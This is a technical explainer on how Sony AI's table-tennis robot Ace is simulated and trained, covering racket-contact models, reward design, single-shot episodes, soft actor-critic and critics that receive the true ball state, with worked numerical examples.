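A racket is harder to model than a table because it moves and its rubber stretches. The rubber grips a spinning ball, stretches sideways and springs back. In six tests by Nakashima and colleagues, the ball's contact point arrived with a sideways speed of 3.7 to 3.9 m/s and left at 2.0 to 2.4 m/s in the opposite direction. Ordinary friction could have stopped this sideways motion but not reversed it, so the standard racket model makes the sideways push proportional to the contact point's speed, with a fixed constant. The restitution is also fixed, at 0.81 in the paper by Nakashima and colleagues and 0.73 in the later thesis.

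The *Nature* version added a small neural network that corrected the result of the racket formula. For the June version, Conti and colleagues revised the formula as well. They started with restitution, which now falls as the impact gets harder:

e_r = 0.878 − 0.020 |v_n|

Here v_n is the speed at which the ball and racket approach each other, measured at right angles to the racket's surface. Suppose a ball without spin arrives at 10 m/s and the racket meets it squarely at 5 m/s. The relative speed is 15 m/s, so e_r is 0.578, and the ball leaves the racket at 8.7 m/s relative to it. Because the racket is moving forward at 5 m/s, the ball flies back at 13.7 m/s. With a constant restitution of 0.73, it would fly back at 16 m/s. This fits with what Conti and colleagues found, that the 2011 model tends to overestimate the speed of the return. A policy trained with the constant would swing too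 gently, and some of its real shots would drop into the net.

The second change accounts for the rubber's grip with a sideways coefficient of restitution, e_t = 0.819 − 0.010 |v_T|, which is the fraction of the contact point's sideways speed that the rubber returns in the opposite direction. An e_t of zero would mean the ball rolls, as on the table. Suppose a ball with 300 rad/s of topspin flies level at 10 m/s into a stationary vertical racket. The front of the ball moves downward at 6 m/s, so e_t is 0.76. The rubber pushes the ball upward and removes almost all of its spin, and the ball leaves at 6.8 m/s horizontally and 4.2 m/s upward, an angle of about 32 degrees. The policy must learn to close the racket to keep the return low, and how far depends on e_t.

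The third change reduces the ball's spin about the axis perpendicular to the racket to 80.5 per cent of its value before contact, whereas the standard model left that spin unchanged.

#### Hits away from the centre

The point of contact matters because Ace's racket turns as it swings, at up to 20 rad/s according to Mukai and colleagues. A point 5 centimetres from the centre can therefore move up to 1 m/s faster or slower than the centre. If the contact point moves 1 m/s faster than the centre in the example with the 15 m/s impact, the ball leaves about 1.3 m/s faster and travels 25 centimetres further in a fifth of a second. The 2011 model and the *Nature* version ignored this rotation and treated the whole surface as moving at the centre's velocity.

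A circle with a radius of 7 centimetres fits inside the blade, so a ball can miss the centre by several centimetres and still hit the rubber. Mukai and colleagues aimed to position the racket much more accurately, to within 0.4 centimetres, because of this effect of rotation. However, the ball can miss the centre even when the motors position the racket accurately. Conti and colleagues say that the policy currently lacks control over where the ball hits the racket, and that this is an important reason why shots miss their target.

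Conti and colleagues also found that accuracy deteriorates significantly for hits far from the racket's centre. Between 5 and 8 centimetres out, the ball can hit the raised logo on the rubber near the handle. Further out, it can hit the racket's edge or unevenly tensioned rubber. Adding the racket's rotation to the 2011 model reduced its errors by only about 1 to 18 per cent, depending on the component of the ball's motion, so most of the improvement in the June version must have other causes.

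#### The residual network

The June version uses a residual neural network to predict the formula's remaining errors. Its input is eight numbers, measured relative to the racket and taking the racket's rotation into account: three for the ball's velocity, three for its spin and two for the point of contact. For each component of the ball's velocity and spin after the hit, the network outputs a correction and an estimate of the uncertainty.

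The uncertainty estimates help the network to learn from imperfect recordings. In training, each component of a prediction incurs a penalty of

log σ + (error)² / (2σ²)

where σ is the uncertainty that the network has estimated. For an error of 1 m/s, the penalty is 0.5 if σ is 1 m/s but about 10.9 if σ is 0.2 m/s. The network therefore has to estimate a large σ where its predictions are poor, while the first term discourages it from doing so everywhere. As a result, noisy contacts have less influence on the corrections than clean ones. Conti and colleagues do not say that the simulator uses σ to vary the outcome of a hit. They do suggest improving the estimates so that hits near the logo or the edge carry more uncertainty.

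Neural networks can give arbitrary results for inputs unlike those they were trained on. The simulator therefore multiplies the network's correction by a factor β between 0 and 1 before adding it to the formula's result. For example, if the correction is 2 m/s and β is 0.25, the simulator adds 0.5 m/s. To find β, it groups the recorded contacts into clusters and measures the distance from the new contact to the nearest cluster centre. β falls exponentially as this distance grows, so the simulator uses the formula almost alone for contacts very different from the recorded ones.

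This safeguard is particularly useful in reinforcement learning because, early in training, the policy swings in ways that no recorded stroke resembles. If the network wrongly added speed or spin to such a hit, the policy could earn reward for a stroke that would fail on a real table, and training would reinforce it. The formula can also be wrong, but its errors follow from simple physical assumptions and are less erratic. However, all 11,000 recorded contacts come from Ace's own racket, so the correction works best for strokes that earlier policies already played. The network adds little correction for a new kind of stroke until the robot has played it in matches and the team has refitted the model.

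Compared with both earlier versions, the June version reduced the median error in the ball's velocity after a racket hit by around 43 to 62 per cent, and in its spin by around 45 to 49 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the *Nature* version, because the team fitted it to the earlier dataset, and the robot's hardware and the level of its opponents may also have been different when that data was collected.

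### The landing error

The most useful test for match play covers both racket contact and flight. Conti and colleagues started the simulation at the last measurement before the robot hit the ball and ran it until the ball fell to table height. They compared the simulated landing point with the real one. The median error was 0.37 metres with the 2011 model and 0.15 metres with the June version. At the 75th percentile, the error fell from about 0.60 to 0.25 metres.

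The opponent's half of the table is 1.37 metres long and 1.53 metres wide, so with an error of 0.37 metres, a shot aimed near the end line would often miss. Conti and colleagues see the improvement as the difference between merely getting the ball back and placing it in a chosen part of the table. An error of 0.15 metres is still too large for aiming close to a line, and a quarter of the shots were off by more than 0.25 metres. Conti and colleagues give no landing error for the *Nature* version, so the 59 per cent does not measure how much the models improved between the two Sony versions.

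Conti and colleagues say the racket model is the main source of the remaining error, because the flight errors were generally below 2 centimetres. This argument is weaker if those flight errors were calculated using fitted starting velocities, but the conclusion is probably still right, because an error of 0.5 m/s in the speed of a return would move the landing point by 15 centimetres over 0.3 seconds of flight.

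Some of the error probably comes from the measurements of the racket rather than the contact model. Besides the possible 0.7-degree error in the racket's angle, Conti and colleagues estimate an error of about 0.2 m/s in its velocity. Mukai and colleagues calculated that for a flat shot from 2 metres behind the net to the far end of the table, an error of 0.003 radians in the ball's direction moves the landing point by 10 centimetres. An error of 0.7 degrees is 0.012 radians, four times as much. Better contact formulas cannot remove this part of the error, and Conti and colleagues want to measure the racket directly.

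The errors might also be larger on new matches. Conti and colleagues report no held-out test set for the physics models, and they appear to have fitted and tested the June version on the same games. By contrast, Bi and colleagues tested their path-predicting network on 500 of about 105,000 recordings, which they had kept out of training.

This probably makes little difference to the flight results or to the racket formula, which has only five numbers fitted to 11,000 contacts. It matters more for the residual network, because a network can learn accidental details of its training data. Conti and colleagues used dropout and weight decay, which are common ways to limit such overfitting, but they do not report how much of the improvement came from the network and how much from the new formula. The gains in racket contact and landing position may therefore be somewhat smaller on new matches.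 Overfitting is unlikely to explain most of the fall in landing error, from 0.37 to 0.15 metres, because the fall is so large.

Errors in the simpler parts of the physics can also make a robot lose points. Bi and colleagues trained policies in simulators with a drag coefficient of 0.4 instead of 0.55, a table restitution of 0.9 instead of 0.98, or both. They then tested them on balls from a simulator with the correct values. In all three cases, the policies returned more balls with forecasts of the ball's path from the correct simulator than with forecasts from the wrong one. On the real robot, Torrente and colleagues traced 17 of 46 failed serves to inaccuracies in the simulation and its contact physics.

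## What the policy is asked to learn: single shots, skills and rewards

The simulator calculates what the ball will do, but reinforcement learning also needs an exactly defined task. The team had to choose what information the policy receives, what commands it produces, when an attempt ends and what earns reward. Bi and colleagues write the policy as a function π that produces a movement command u at each moment t:

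u_t = π(s_t, X_t)

Here s_t is the state of the robot's joints and X_t describes the ball. The policy also has to play different kinds of return on request, so it needs a third input, the desired skill g.

### What the policy receives

Sony has described two ways of giving the policy information about the ball. According to Sony AI, the policy that played the matches in the *Nature* article learned only from realistic sensor readings, which arrive late and contain errors. Its input does not include a prediction of where the ball will meet the racket, so the network has to learn to anticipate the ball's path by combining the position and spin measurements.

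In the June 2026 paper by Bi and colleagues, a separate program forecasts the ball's path. The policy then receives the ball states expected 115, 120 and 125 milliseconds ahead, or 170 to 180 milliseconds ahead in another version. Each state has nine numbers, so 27 numbers describe the ball. At 20 m/s the ball travels 2.3 metres in 115 milliseconds, so the policy reacts to a predicted position well ahead of the real ball. This makes the problem easier to learn, but the robot swings at the wrong place if the forecast is wrong. Bi and colleagues used this policy in rallies between people and a robot arm, and they do not say that it played in the official matches.

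The inputs that Bi and colleagues list do not include the opponent. Kartikeya Walia, an engineering lecturer, reports in Robohub's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (2026) that the cameras also track the opponent and the opponent's racket. However, Dürr told Sony AI that the policy basically needs the ball's position and spin. A policy that receives no data on the opponent cannot aim away from where the opponent is standing or, as people do, read a stroke before the ball leaves the racket.

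Ace's symmetry makes the task smaller. The robot has no separate forehand and backhand, so, as Mukai and colleagues explain, the team can add mirror images of its training data. The policy can therefore learn about two balls from each practice attempt. In the mirror image, a topspin ball to the robot's left becomes a topspin ball to its right, sidespin changes direction, and a request to aim left becomes a request to aim right.

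### From commands to a smooth swing

Walia reports that Ace recalculates its movement every few tens of milliseconds. Sony AI's project page, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, gives a control cycle of 1 kHz, or one command per millisecond. Both figures can be right if the network revises the movement at the slower rate and a faster program fills in the positions between revisions. Mukai and colleagues describe hardware that fits this reading, in which a control computer generates target trajectories and sends every motor a new target position each millisecond. However, the project page attributes the 1 kHz cycle to the policy itself, and neither source gives the rate at which the network runs.

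Suppose, as an invented example, that a joint is at 0.50 radians and turning at 2 rad/s, and the policy outputs a speed of 5 rad/s to be reached 30 milliseconds later. The faster program could spread this change over 30 target positions, raising the speed by 0.1 rad/s each millisecond. The joint would then reach 0.605 radians at 5 rad/s. The next 30 positions would start from that position and speed, so neither would jump if the policy output a different speed. Sony AI does not say whether the real policy outputs speeds, positions or something else.

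The program must also keep the arm from hitting the table or itself. According to 虎嗅网's *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, Ace combines its learned policy with constrained optimization, a search for the best path that obeys fixed limits. For a robot arm, these limits would typically include the range, speed and acceleration of each joint and a minimum distance from the table. If the policy produced a swing that would drive the racket into the table's edge, the search would return a similar swing that clears it. The commentary does not give Sony's actual limits or equations.

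Frequent revision matters because the first movement is often wrong. Mukai and colleagues cite a study of top players, which found that a player hits the ball 0.66 seconds after the opponent does, on average. With one revision every 30 milliseconds, a policy could correct its stroke about 22 times in that interval. Walia describes a rally in which the ball clipped the net and changed course, but Ace still returned it and won the point. A robot that couldn't change its swing after the opponent hit the ball would probably have missed.

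### One ball per episode

Bi and colleagues trained the policy "entirely on single shots in simulation". Each episode starts from a sampled ball state, and the policy has one chance to return that ball. They measure success by the return rate, the percentage of balls the policy sends back onto the opponent's side of the table.

Reaching the ball is only part of the task. When Bi and colleagues replayed 200 recorded rally strokes by professional-level players, the policy in the best of their four set-ups hit 170 balls but returned only 117. With a reward of 1 for a return and 0 for everything else, the 53 failed hits would score the same as the 30 complete misses, even though a hit that lands just past the table is close to a success.

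Designers therefore often use graded rewards. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, each episode is also one ball and one attempted return, and the task includes a target point in the centre of the opponent's side. *Biologically Inspired Event-Based Perception and Sample-Efficient Learning for High-Speed Table Tennis Robots* (2026) describes a reward that changes during training. The policy first learns to return slow balls onto the table, then to place them near a target, and finally trains on faster balls. Bi and colleagues give a successful return as one example of what their reward covers, but not the full formula.

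Practice on single shots has several advantages over practice on whole rallies. The reward comes soon after the movements that earned it. The simulator does not need an opponent, which would be hard to model because it would have to choose shots as a person does. The team can also decide which balls the policy practises on. In whole rallies, a partly trained policy that returned half of all balls would reach its fifth ball in only one rally in 16, even if its simulated opponent never missed, so it would mostly practise opening shots. With single shots, an episode can start from any stroke in a recorded rally.

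The drawback is that the episode ends before the consequences of the shot appear. A very hard swing may receive full reward even if it leaves the arm stretched out to one side. In a match, the next ball comes quickly. Mukai and colleagues timed two players from a Japanese professional league and found that each hit the ball every 1.01 seconds on average in match rallies, with a shortest interval of 0.67 seconds. Training on single shots gives the policy no direct incentive to finish its swing in a good position for the next ball. Starting some episodes with the arm in an awkward posture could partly make up for this, but neither Mukai and colleagues nor Bi and colleagues say whether the team did so.

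Single shots also leave out what the opponent does next. A slow, high ball to the middle of the table and a fast one to the corner are both successful returns, but a good player will attack the slow one. The elite player Rui Takenaka took advantage of such easy returns against Ace. eWeek's *Sony’s Ping-Pong Robot ‘Ace’ Is Beating Elite Human Players* (2026) quotes her as saying that when she served with little spin, Ace "returned a simpler ball", which she could attack on her next shot. The return rate counts those returns as successes. This is the kind of weakness one would expect from single-shot training, though her account does not prove that the training caused it.

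A designer can reduce this problem by estimating how good a return is without playing out the rest of the rally. When testing their policy, Bi and colleagues did this with a classifier trained on data from professional players. It estimates the chance that a return wins the point, based on the ball's state at landing and its height over the net. They report this estimate as a measure of shot quality and do not say that it was part of the reward.

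### Self-play and the figure of 3,000 hours

Other accounts describe a different kind of training, self-play. "The robot plays against itself to improve," Spranger told Sony AI, and Walia writes of millions of virtual rallies, "including self-play". In self-play, two copies of a policy face each other in the simulator, and each copy's return becomes the other's incoming ball. This would teach much of what single shots leave out, because the episode can run until one side wins the point, so the policy can learn that a weak return invites an attack.

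eWeek makes the most specific version of the claim, reporting that Ace spent 3,000 hours playing against itself before it touched a real racket. It gives no source for the number, which does not appear in Sony AI's April and June 2026 descriptions of the project. The number could still be correct for simulated play. At about one second per shot, 3,000 hours would hold roughly 11 million single shots, which fits Walia's "millions" if each "rally" was one attempted return. But 3,000 hours would also hold about two million five-second rallies, so the number fits both accounts. If the 3,000 hours were real time, one training run would have taken 125 days, which is hard to reconcile with the team's repeated retraining.

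The single-shot account has much better support. Bi and colleagues, including Dürr, state it outright in a technical paper. The practice shots taken from recorded human play also fit this account.

When the team improved Ace after April 2025, it added shots from matches against stronger human players. This is further evidence that copies of Ace did not produce most of the practice balls, since the team would otherwise have had less need for those shots. Copies would also have been poor practice for matches against professionals, because Sony AI's own comparison shows that Ace cannot match the extremely high spin professionals produce.

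Some evidence points against single-shot training. Conti and colleagues mention the "full game simulations required to train RL policies", which could suggest whole rallies or matches. However, they use the phrase to explain why slow fluid simulations are impractical, so they may only mean that the simulator has to cover flight, table and racket together. Spranger may have been speaking loosely about practice without a human partner. The team may also have used self-play at an earlier stage, or for a part of the system that Bi and colleagues do not describe. It is therefore close to certain that the policy in the June 2026 paper was trained on single shots, and very likely that the main training of the match policies used them too.

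Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, distinguished the skill of making a stroke from the tactics of a rally and the strategy of a match. He told Sony AI that most of the reinforcement learning was at the level of skill.

### One network for many skills

A policy that always played its safest return would soon become predictable. The team therefore trained Ace to play the same ball in different ways, and a separate part of the system chooses among them during a match. In April 2025, Ace used a bank of different networks for this. For the 2026 matches against professionals, Sony AI replaced the bank with a single network that has nine skills. Each skill combines a direction (left, middle or right) with a type of spin (topspin, backspin or "free", which presumably leaves the spin to the policy).

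Bi and colleagues say their own multi-skill policy uses universal value function approximators, a method they credit to Schaul and colleagues (2015). A value function estimates future reward, as the critic does, and an approximator is a network that learns this function. It is universal because it takes the goal as an input, so one network covers every goal. The critic's estimate Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a, g), the reward to expect from movement a in situation s when the wanted skill is g.

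Suppose a topspin ball is coming towards the middle of the robot's side. The policy could brush up the back of the ball towards the left or cut down behind it towards the right. With invented values, the critic might rate the two strokes like this:

| Stroke | Wanted: topspin to the left | Wanted: backspin to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Brush upward, aim left | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Cut downward, aim right | 0.05 | 0.70 |

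Without the request as an input, a critic could only learn the average for each stroke across requests. If both requests were equally common, that average would be 0.45 for the upward stroke and about 0.38 for the downward one. The policy would always brush upward and fail nearly every request for backspin. With the request as an input, the same network can learn both strokes.

Sharing one network across the skills also reduces the training needed. For every skill, the policy has to judge the same incoming ball and bring the racket to roughly the same place, and nine separate networks would each have to learn this from scratch. But a single network could blur the skills together. Sony AI fed the requested skill into several layers of the network during training, perhaps so that the skill would still strongly influence the final command.

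Sony AI does not report how often Ace plays the skill it was asked for. The directions do seem coarse enough for a policy that aimed perfectly in simulation to usually hit the correct part of a real table. If left, middle and right each cover a third of the table's width, a ball aimed at the centre of one third can land about 25 centimetres to either side and still be in that third. In the tests by Conti and colleagues, three quarters of real shots landed within 25 centimetres of the simulated landing point, counting both sideways and lengthwise error.

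### The reward for getting into position early

Professional shots left the policy less time to react, and rewarding only the return did not encourage it to prepare. The policy could earn the same reward by lunging at the last moment as by arriving early and swinging from a balanced posture. Sony AI therefore added a reward that depends on the robot's dexterity when it hits the ball. Sony AI does not define dexterity, but in robotics the word usually describes how freely an arm can move its hand in different directions from its current posture. For example, an arm with a bent elbow can push the racket forward or pull it back, while a fully stretched arm can hardly reach any further.

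The team scaled this reward by what happens between the bounce on the robot's side and the hit. It grows in proportion to the time that passes and shrinks in proportion to how far the robot's base moves. Sony AI does not publish the formula, but a simple one with these properties is

R = D × Δt / (Δx + 0.1)

where D is dexterity on a scale from 0 to 1, Δt is the time from bounce to hit in seconds, and Δx is the distance in metres that the base moves in that time. The 0.1 is an invented constant that prevents division by zero when the base stands still. All the numbers in the table are also invented.

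| Stroke | D | Δt (s) | Δx (m) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In position, waits for the ball | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.07 |
| In position, hits early | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| In position, waits, but with the arm stretched | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Still travelling, hits late | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Still travelling, hits early | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Without the constant, Δt / Δx is one divided by the base's average speed after the bounce, so the reward is highest when the base has almost stopped before the ball arrives. Waiting longer helps a robot that has already arrived, but not one whose base keeps moving at the same speed, because the distance grows along with the time. To earn the full reward, the policy has to predict where the ball is going before it bounces and move the base most of the way by then.

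Dürr told Sony AI that Ace tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when it would do better to move back from the table. The team disliked this habit, which nobody had programmed. Dürr said it "just emerged" from training. He suspected that it limits the variety of Ace's shots, and he expected its timing to become more human-like as the policy explores more options in training.

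Sony AI does not explain why the habit emerged, but single-shot practice is a plausible reason. A ball that leaves the table at 7 m/s is 35 centimetres past the bounce after 0.05 seconds and 1.4 metres past it after 0.2 seconds. If the robot hits early, it doesn't have to move back, and errors in the predicted path have less time to grow. Mukai and colleagues also designed a base that makes early hits easier by letting the arm reach over the table as far as the net, where a human player's body would be in the way. If an early return is rewarded as much as a later one, training does little to push the policy towards other ways of playing.

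The positioning reward changes this balance, because a robot that is already in place earns more by waiting for the ball. But Sony AI presents the reward as a way to cope with shorter reaction times. It does not say that the team meant it to stop early hitting, or compare the timing of Ace's hits before and after the change. In April 2026, after most of the year's matches against professionals, Dürr described early hitting as a current habit, although he may have been thinking of the earlier policy.

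The best evidence that the reward had some effect is a comment by Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist in the women's team event, who lost to Ace on 21 April 2026. She told Sony AI that the robot "moves ahead quickly, stops, and then hits", as the strongest human players do, and that this made its shots hard to predict. The reward encourages this behaviour, but by then the robot also had stronger motors and faster ball detection, which would have helped it arrive early.

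## Training with soft actor-critic and a critic that sees the true ball state

Bi and colleagues trained their policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*. The actor is the policy, and "soft" refers to a bonus for varied movements. Sony AI's racing agents use a variant of SAC.

### Stored experience

While the policy runs in the simulator, the program stores each movement a with the situation s in which it was made, the reward r and the next situation s′. To adjust the networks, it draws random batches of these records, including old ones. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) stored up to 5 million records and drew 512 at a time to train the racing agent in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*.

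Many other algorithms need new practice for almost every adjustment. SAC reuses records of earlier practice, so it needs little enough to train some robots without a simulator. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues report that a four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours of real practice. Simulated practice is much easier to collect, but reuse still helps because successes are rare at first. If an untrained policy returns one ball in a thousand, the records of that shot can contribute to many adjustments. They stay useful as the policy improves, because the physics that led from s and a to s′ has not changed.

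### The entropy bonus

In standard SAC, the policy does not compute one fixed movement. For each output it computes a mean and a spread, which define a bell curve, and the program draws the movement at random from that curve. The entropy H measures how spread out the curve is. SAC trains the policy to maximize the sum, over the whole episode, of

r + α H

where α is the entropy weight.

The bonus keeps the policy from settling on the first stroke that works. If tilting the racket by 10 degrees returns most balls, a policy without the bonus might soon use that angle every time and never discover that 15 degrees works better. Haarnoja and colleagues also say the bonus makes policies more robust. Their walking robot trained only on flat ground but could handle a slope, wooden blocks and steps. Ace needs similar robustness because real balls never behave exactly like simulated ones.

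However, a bell curve has only one peak, so the bonus can produce variations on a single stroke but not a mix of topspin drives and backspin cuts, each played half the time. Ace gets that kind of variety from the requested skill.

### The critics and their target

SAC trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, whose estimates also include future entropy bonuses. For each stored record, it calculates a target y and adjusts both critics so that their estimates for s and a move closer to it:

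y = r + γ [min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

Here a′ is a new movement that the current policy chooses in s′, and π(a′ | s′) is the probability density of that choice. The discount γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The target combines the reward the policy received with the critics' estimate of what comes next.

Take a moment in the middle of a swing, with illustrative numbers. The reward is 0 because the ball has not yet landed on the other side. The discount is 0.99, the critics value the next movement at 0.62 and 0.58, the entropy weight is 0.1 and the log-probability is −1.5. The smaller critic value is 0.58, and the bonus is −0.1 × (−1.5) = 0.15. The target is

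y = 0 + 0.99 × (0.58 + 0.15) ≈ 0.72

If one critic values the stored movement at 0.60, the algorithm changes that critic's weights slightly to move the estimate closer to 0.72.

SAC uses the smaller of the two values because a single critic tends to score movements too highly. The policy shifts towards movements with high scores, including those scored high by mistake, and the target spreads these errors to the scores of earlier movements. Two critics with different starting weights are less likely to both overrate the same movement. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC could learn even a difficult simulated task with one critic but learned significantly faster with two.

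The values 0.62 and 0.58 come from slowly changing copies of the critics. Without these copies, each adjustment to the critics would also immediately move the target, which can make training unstable.

The entropy weight has to suit the size of the reward. If a stroke has 22 movements and each later one earns a bonus of 0.15, the bonuses add up to almost 3, while a successful return earns only 1 in the simplest scheme. The policy could then gain more from moving randomly than from returning the ball. With a weight of 0.01, which Lee and colleagues used, the bonuses would total about 0.3. The later version of SAC adjusts the weight automatically, raising it when the policy's average entropy is below a chosen level and lowering it when the entropy is above that level. Bi and colleagues cite the original version, in which the user has to find the right balance, and do not give their settings.

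The last movement of an episode has no next situation, so its target is just the reward, which is 1 if the return succeeds. Leaving the bonuses aside, the movement before it then gets a target of 0.99, and the one before that 0.98. A return that is certain to succeed 22 movements later is worth about 0.80.

With this one-step target, the reward influences the start of the swing only after many rounds of adjustment. Lee and colleagues' racing agent used a target that sums seven steps of real rewards before relying on the critics, so a reward can reach back 22 movements in four rounds. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and Plaat, 2026) compared six kinds of critic for SAC and found that multi-step targets work well with stored records. Bi and colleagues do not say which kind they used.

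### The policy update

To improve the policy, SAC takes a stored situation s, lets the current policy choose a movement a, and changes the policy's weights to increase

min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)) − α log π(a | s)

Because each critic is a neural network, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in any part of the movement would change the score. Suppose the policy tilts the racket forward by 10 degrees, the score is 0.58, and one more degree would raise it by 0.02. The algorithm then shifts the policy's mean towards a larger tilt. It adjusts all of the policy's outputs this way at once, without waiting for a swing that combines the right changes by chance. But errors in the critics lead directly to errors in the policy.

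### Two balls that look alike

In standard SAC, the policy and the critics receive the same description of the situation. Ace's critic Q(x, a), which the team uses only in training, receives the exact ball state x, while the policy π(a | o) receives only the measurements o. The critic therefore scores each movement using the ball's true position, velocity and spin, even though the policy chose the movement from late and noisy measurements.

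The difference between x and o matters most when two different balls produce nearly the same measurements. For example, two balls might both travel at 12.5 m/s, one with 250 rad/s of topspin and the other with 400. By the flight formulas of Conti and colleagues, their paths bend almost equally and the drag differs only slightly. After 50 milliseconds, they are about 3 millimetres apart, which is roughly the error of the camera system. The bounce hardly separates them either, since both lose about 1.4 m/s of forward speed if they land at 11.5 m/s forward and 3 m/s downward. If the logo is also out of sight of all three spin cameras, the spin readings do not help.

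The two balls still need different strokes. After the bounce, the first has about 360 rad/s of topspin and the second about 505 rad/s. If each hit a stationary vertical racket at 10 m/s, the first would leave at an angle of about 36 degrees and the second at about 46 degrees, so the policy has to close the racket (tilt its face downward) further for the second ball. The table gives invented critic scores for three racket angles.

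| Racket angle | 250 rad/s | 400 rad/s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly closed | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Moderately closed | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Strongly closed | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The critic can learn the separate scores because it receives the exact spin. The policy receives the same measurements for both balls, so it cannot choose a different angle for each. Updates from the first ball move it towards a slightly closed racket, and updates from the second towards a strongly closed one. Over many practice shots, it settles on the moderate angle, which has the best average score.

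That average depends on how common each ball is. If three quarters of these balls had 250 rad/s of topspin, the slightly closed racket would average 0.73 and the moderate one 0.69. The policy would then learn to choose the slightly closed racket, which suits the more common spin. It can learn this way to anticipate a ball from what usually follows similar measurements, as long as the practice shots resemble its opponents' shots.

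The critic's scores also train the policy to use any measurement that helps tell the balls apart. If the logo comes into view later in the flight, the policy can score 0.90 on one ball and 0.85 on the other by responding to the spin reading. If the reading is often wrong, relying on it leads to low scores, so the policy learns to give it less weight. Engineers call combining different measurements in this way sensor fusion. But the critic cannot give the policy the spin, so if the measurements never reveal it, the policy cannot exceed the 0.68 average even with a perfect critic.

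A critic without privileged information would have to learn the averages from the measurements alone. In principle, this could lead to the same policy, but learning would be harder. The same stroke with the same measurements could succeed once and fail the next time, and the critic would have to infer the ball's likely path from noisy data. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) argues that the true state helps by making the critic's task easier, since it serves as a ready-made summary of the measurements, and that it does not make the scores more informative for the policy.

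### Dürr's account and the missing comparison

Dürr had not expected the method to work on a real robot, but he changed his mind when he saw the results of internal experiments by researchers on the perception and control teams. He said that giving the critic privileged information let the policy learn sensor fusion and anticipate the ball's trajectory. According to Sony AI, the policy learned to do this without being told how.

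Dürr's initial doubt makes his account more convincing, and the account supports the claim that the method worked. But Sony AI gives no results for Ace with and without the privileged critic, so the account can't support an estimate of how much the method helped. The paper by Bi and colleagues doesn't provide one either. It doesn't mention a privileged critic, and its policy receives forecasts of the ball's path, so a separate program has already done much of the sensor fusion.

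The closest published comparisons come from Sony AI's racing agents. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), Vasco, Seno and colleagues trained a policy that received a small camera image and data such as the car's speed. Its critic received the exact shape of the track ahead in place of the image. When the team gave the critic the image instead, lap times got worse, and one of five training runs failed to produce an agent that could drive. Lee and colleagues did a similar test in races against 19 computer-controlled cars. Their full agent consistently won, while the version without a privileged critic lost most of its test races.

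These are large effects, but they probably overstate the benefit for Ace. In both racing tests, the critic without privileged information had to learn to interpret images, which is hard. Ace's measurements are already positions and spins, so a critic limited to them would have had much less to learn. But Ace's measurements are late and noisy in ways that a game's are not, and such a critic would also have had to deal with that.

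### When the true state can mislead

A critic that receives only the true state can also train the policy badly. Baisero and Amato point out that future reward depends on the policy's next actions, which depend on its past measurements, and the true state does not include those measurements. Suppose the 400 rad/s ball arrives twice, and the policy has seen the logo only the first time. Given the scores in the table, its expected score is 0.85 the first time and 0.66 the second. A critic that receives only the ball state has to give both cases the same value, which would be about 0.76 if they were equally common.

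An error like this is harmless if it raises or lowers the scores of all movements equally, but it matters when it changes which movement scores highest, especially in tasks where the policy has to act to gain information. In one of Baisero and Amato's test tasks, an agent stands at a fork where one branch leads to heaven and the other to hell, and it can visit a priest to find out which is which. The true state includes the location of heaven, so a state-only critic gives the agent at the fork the same value whether or not it has visited the priest, and the visit appears worthless.

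Baisero and Amato tested their ideas on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs for each setting. The state-only critic was competitive on only one task. On the others it failed, learned a poor solution slowly or became unstable. They also tested a critic that receives both the state s and the history h of measurements and movements. It did as well as or better than the alternatives on all eight tasks, and it was the only one that learned the two versions of the heaven and hell task. Such a critic does not mislead the policy on average, because

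Q(h, a) = E[Q(h, s, a) | h]

The right-hand side is the average score over the states possible given the history, which is exactly the value needed to train the policy. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends this result to any extra information about the state. This is relevant to Ace because the ball state is only part of the simulator's full state.

Sony AI does not say whether Ace's critic also received the policy's measurements. Baisero and Amato's objection applies only if it did not. Even then, the harm was probably small, because the cameras follow the ball whatever the robot does and the policy does not have to move to find out the spin. Baisero and Amato expect a state-only critic to help when a task is close to fully observable. The racing agent of Lee and colleagues also suggests that the problem can be mild. It raced at the level of a human champion even though its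 policy had a memory of earlier images and its critic, as they describe it, had neither a memory nor images.

### Why a privileged critic may learn faster

Avoiding bias does not by itself explain why extra information should help. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, explain it by the limits of the policy's memory. They derived upper bounds on the critic's error after a given amount of training, both for a critic that receives only the policy's memory and for one that also receives the true state. Most terms are similar in the two bounds, but only the bound for the memory-only critic has a term for aliasing.

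Aliasing occurs when the policy's memory is the same in two situations that the full history would distinguish. Suppose the logo was visible 100 milliseconds ago, but the memory covers only the last 50. The full history would show that the ball has 400 rad/s of topspin, while the memory leaves 250 and 400 equally likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between these two beliefs is 0.5. The aliasing term adds up such gaps over time, with later ones discounted, and multiplies the total by 2 / (1 − γ), which is 200 for a discount of 0.99. Even small gaps can therefore make the bound much worse. (If the logo is never visible, there is no aliasing, because the full history cannot separate the balls either.)

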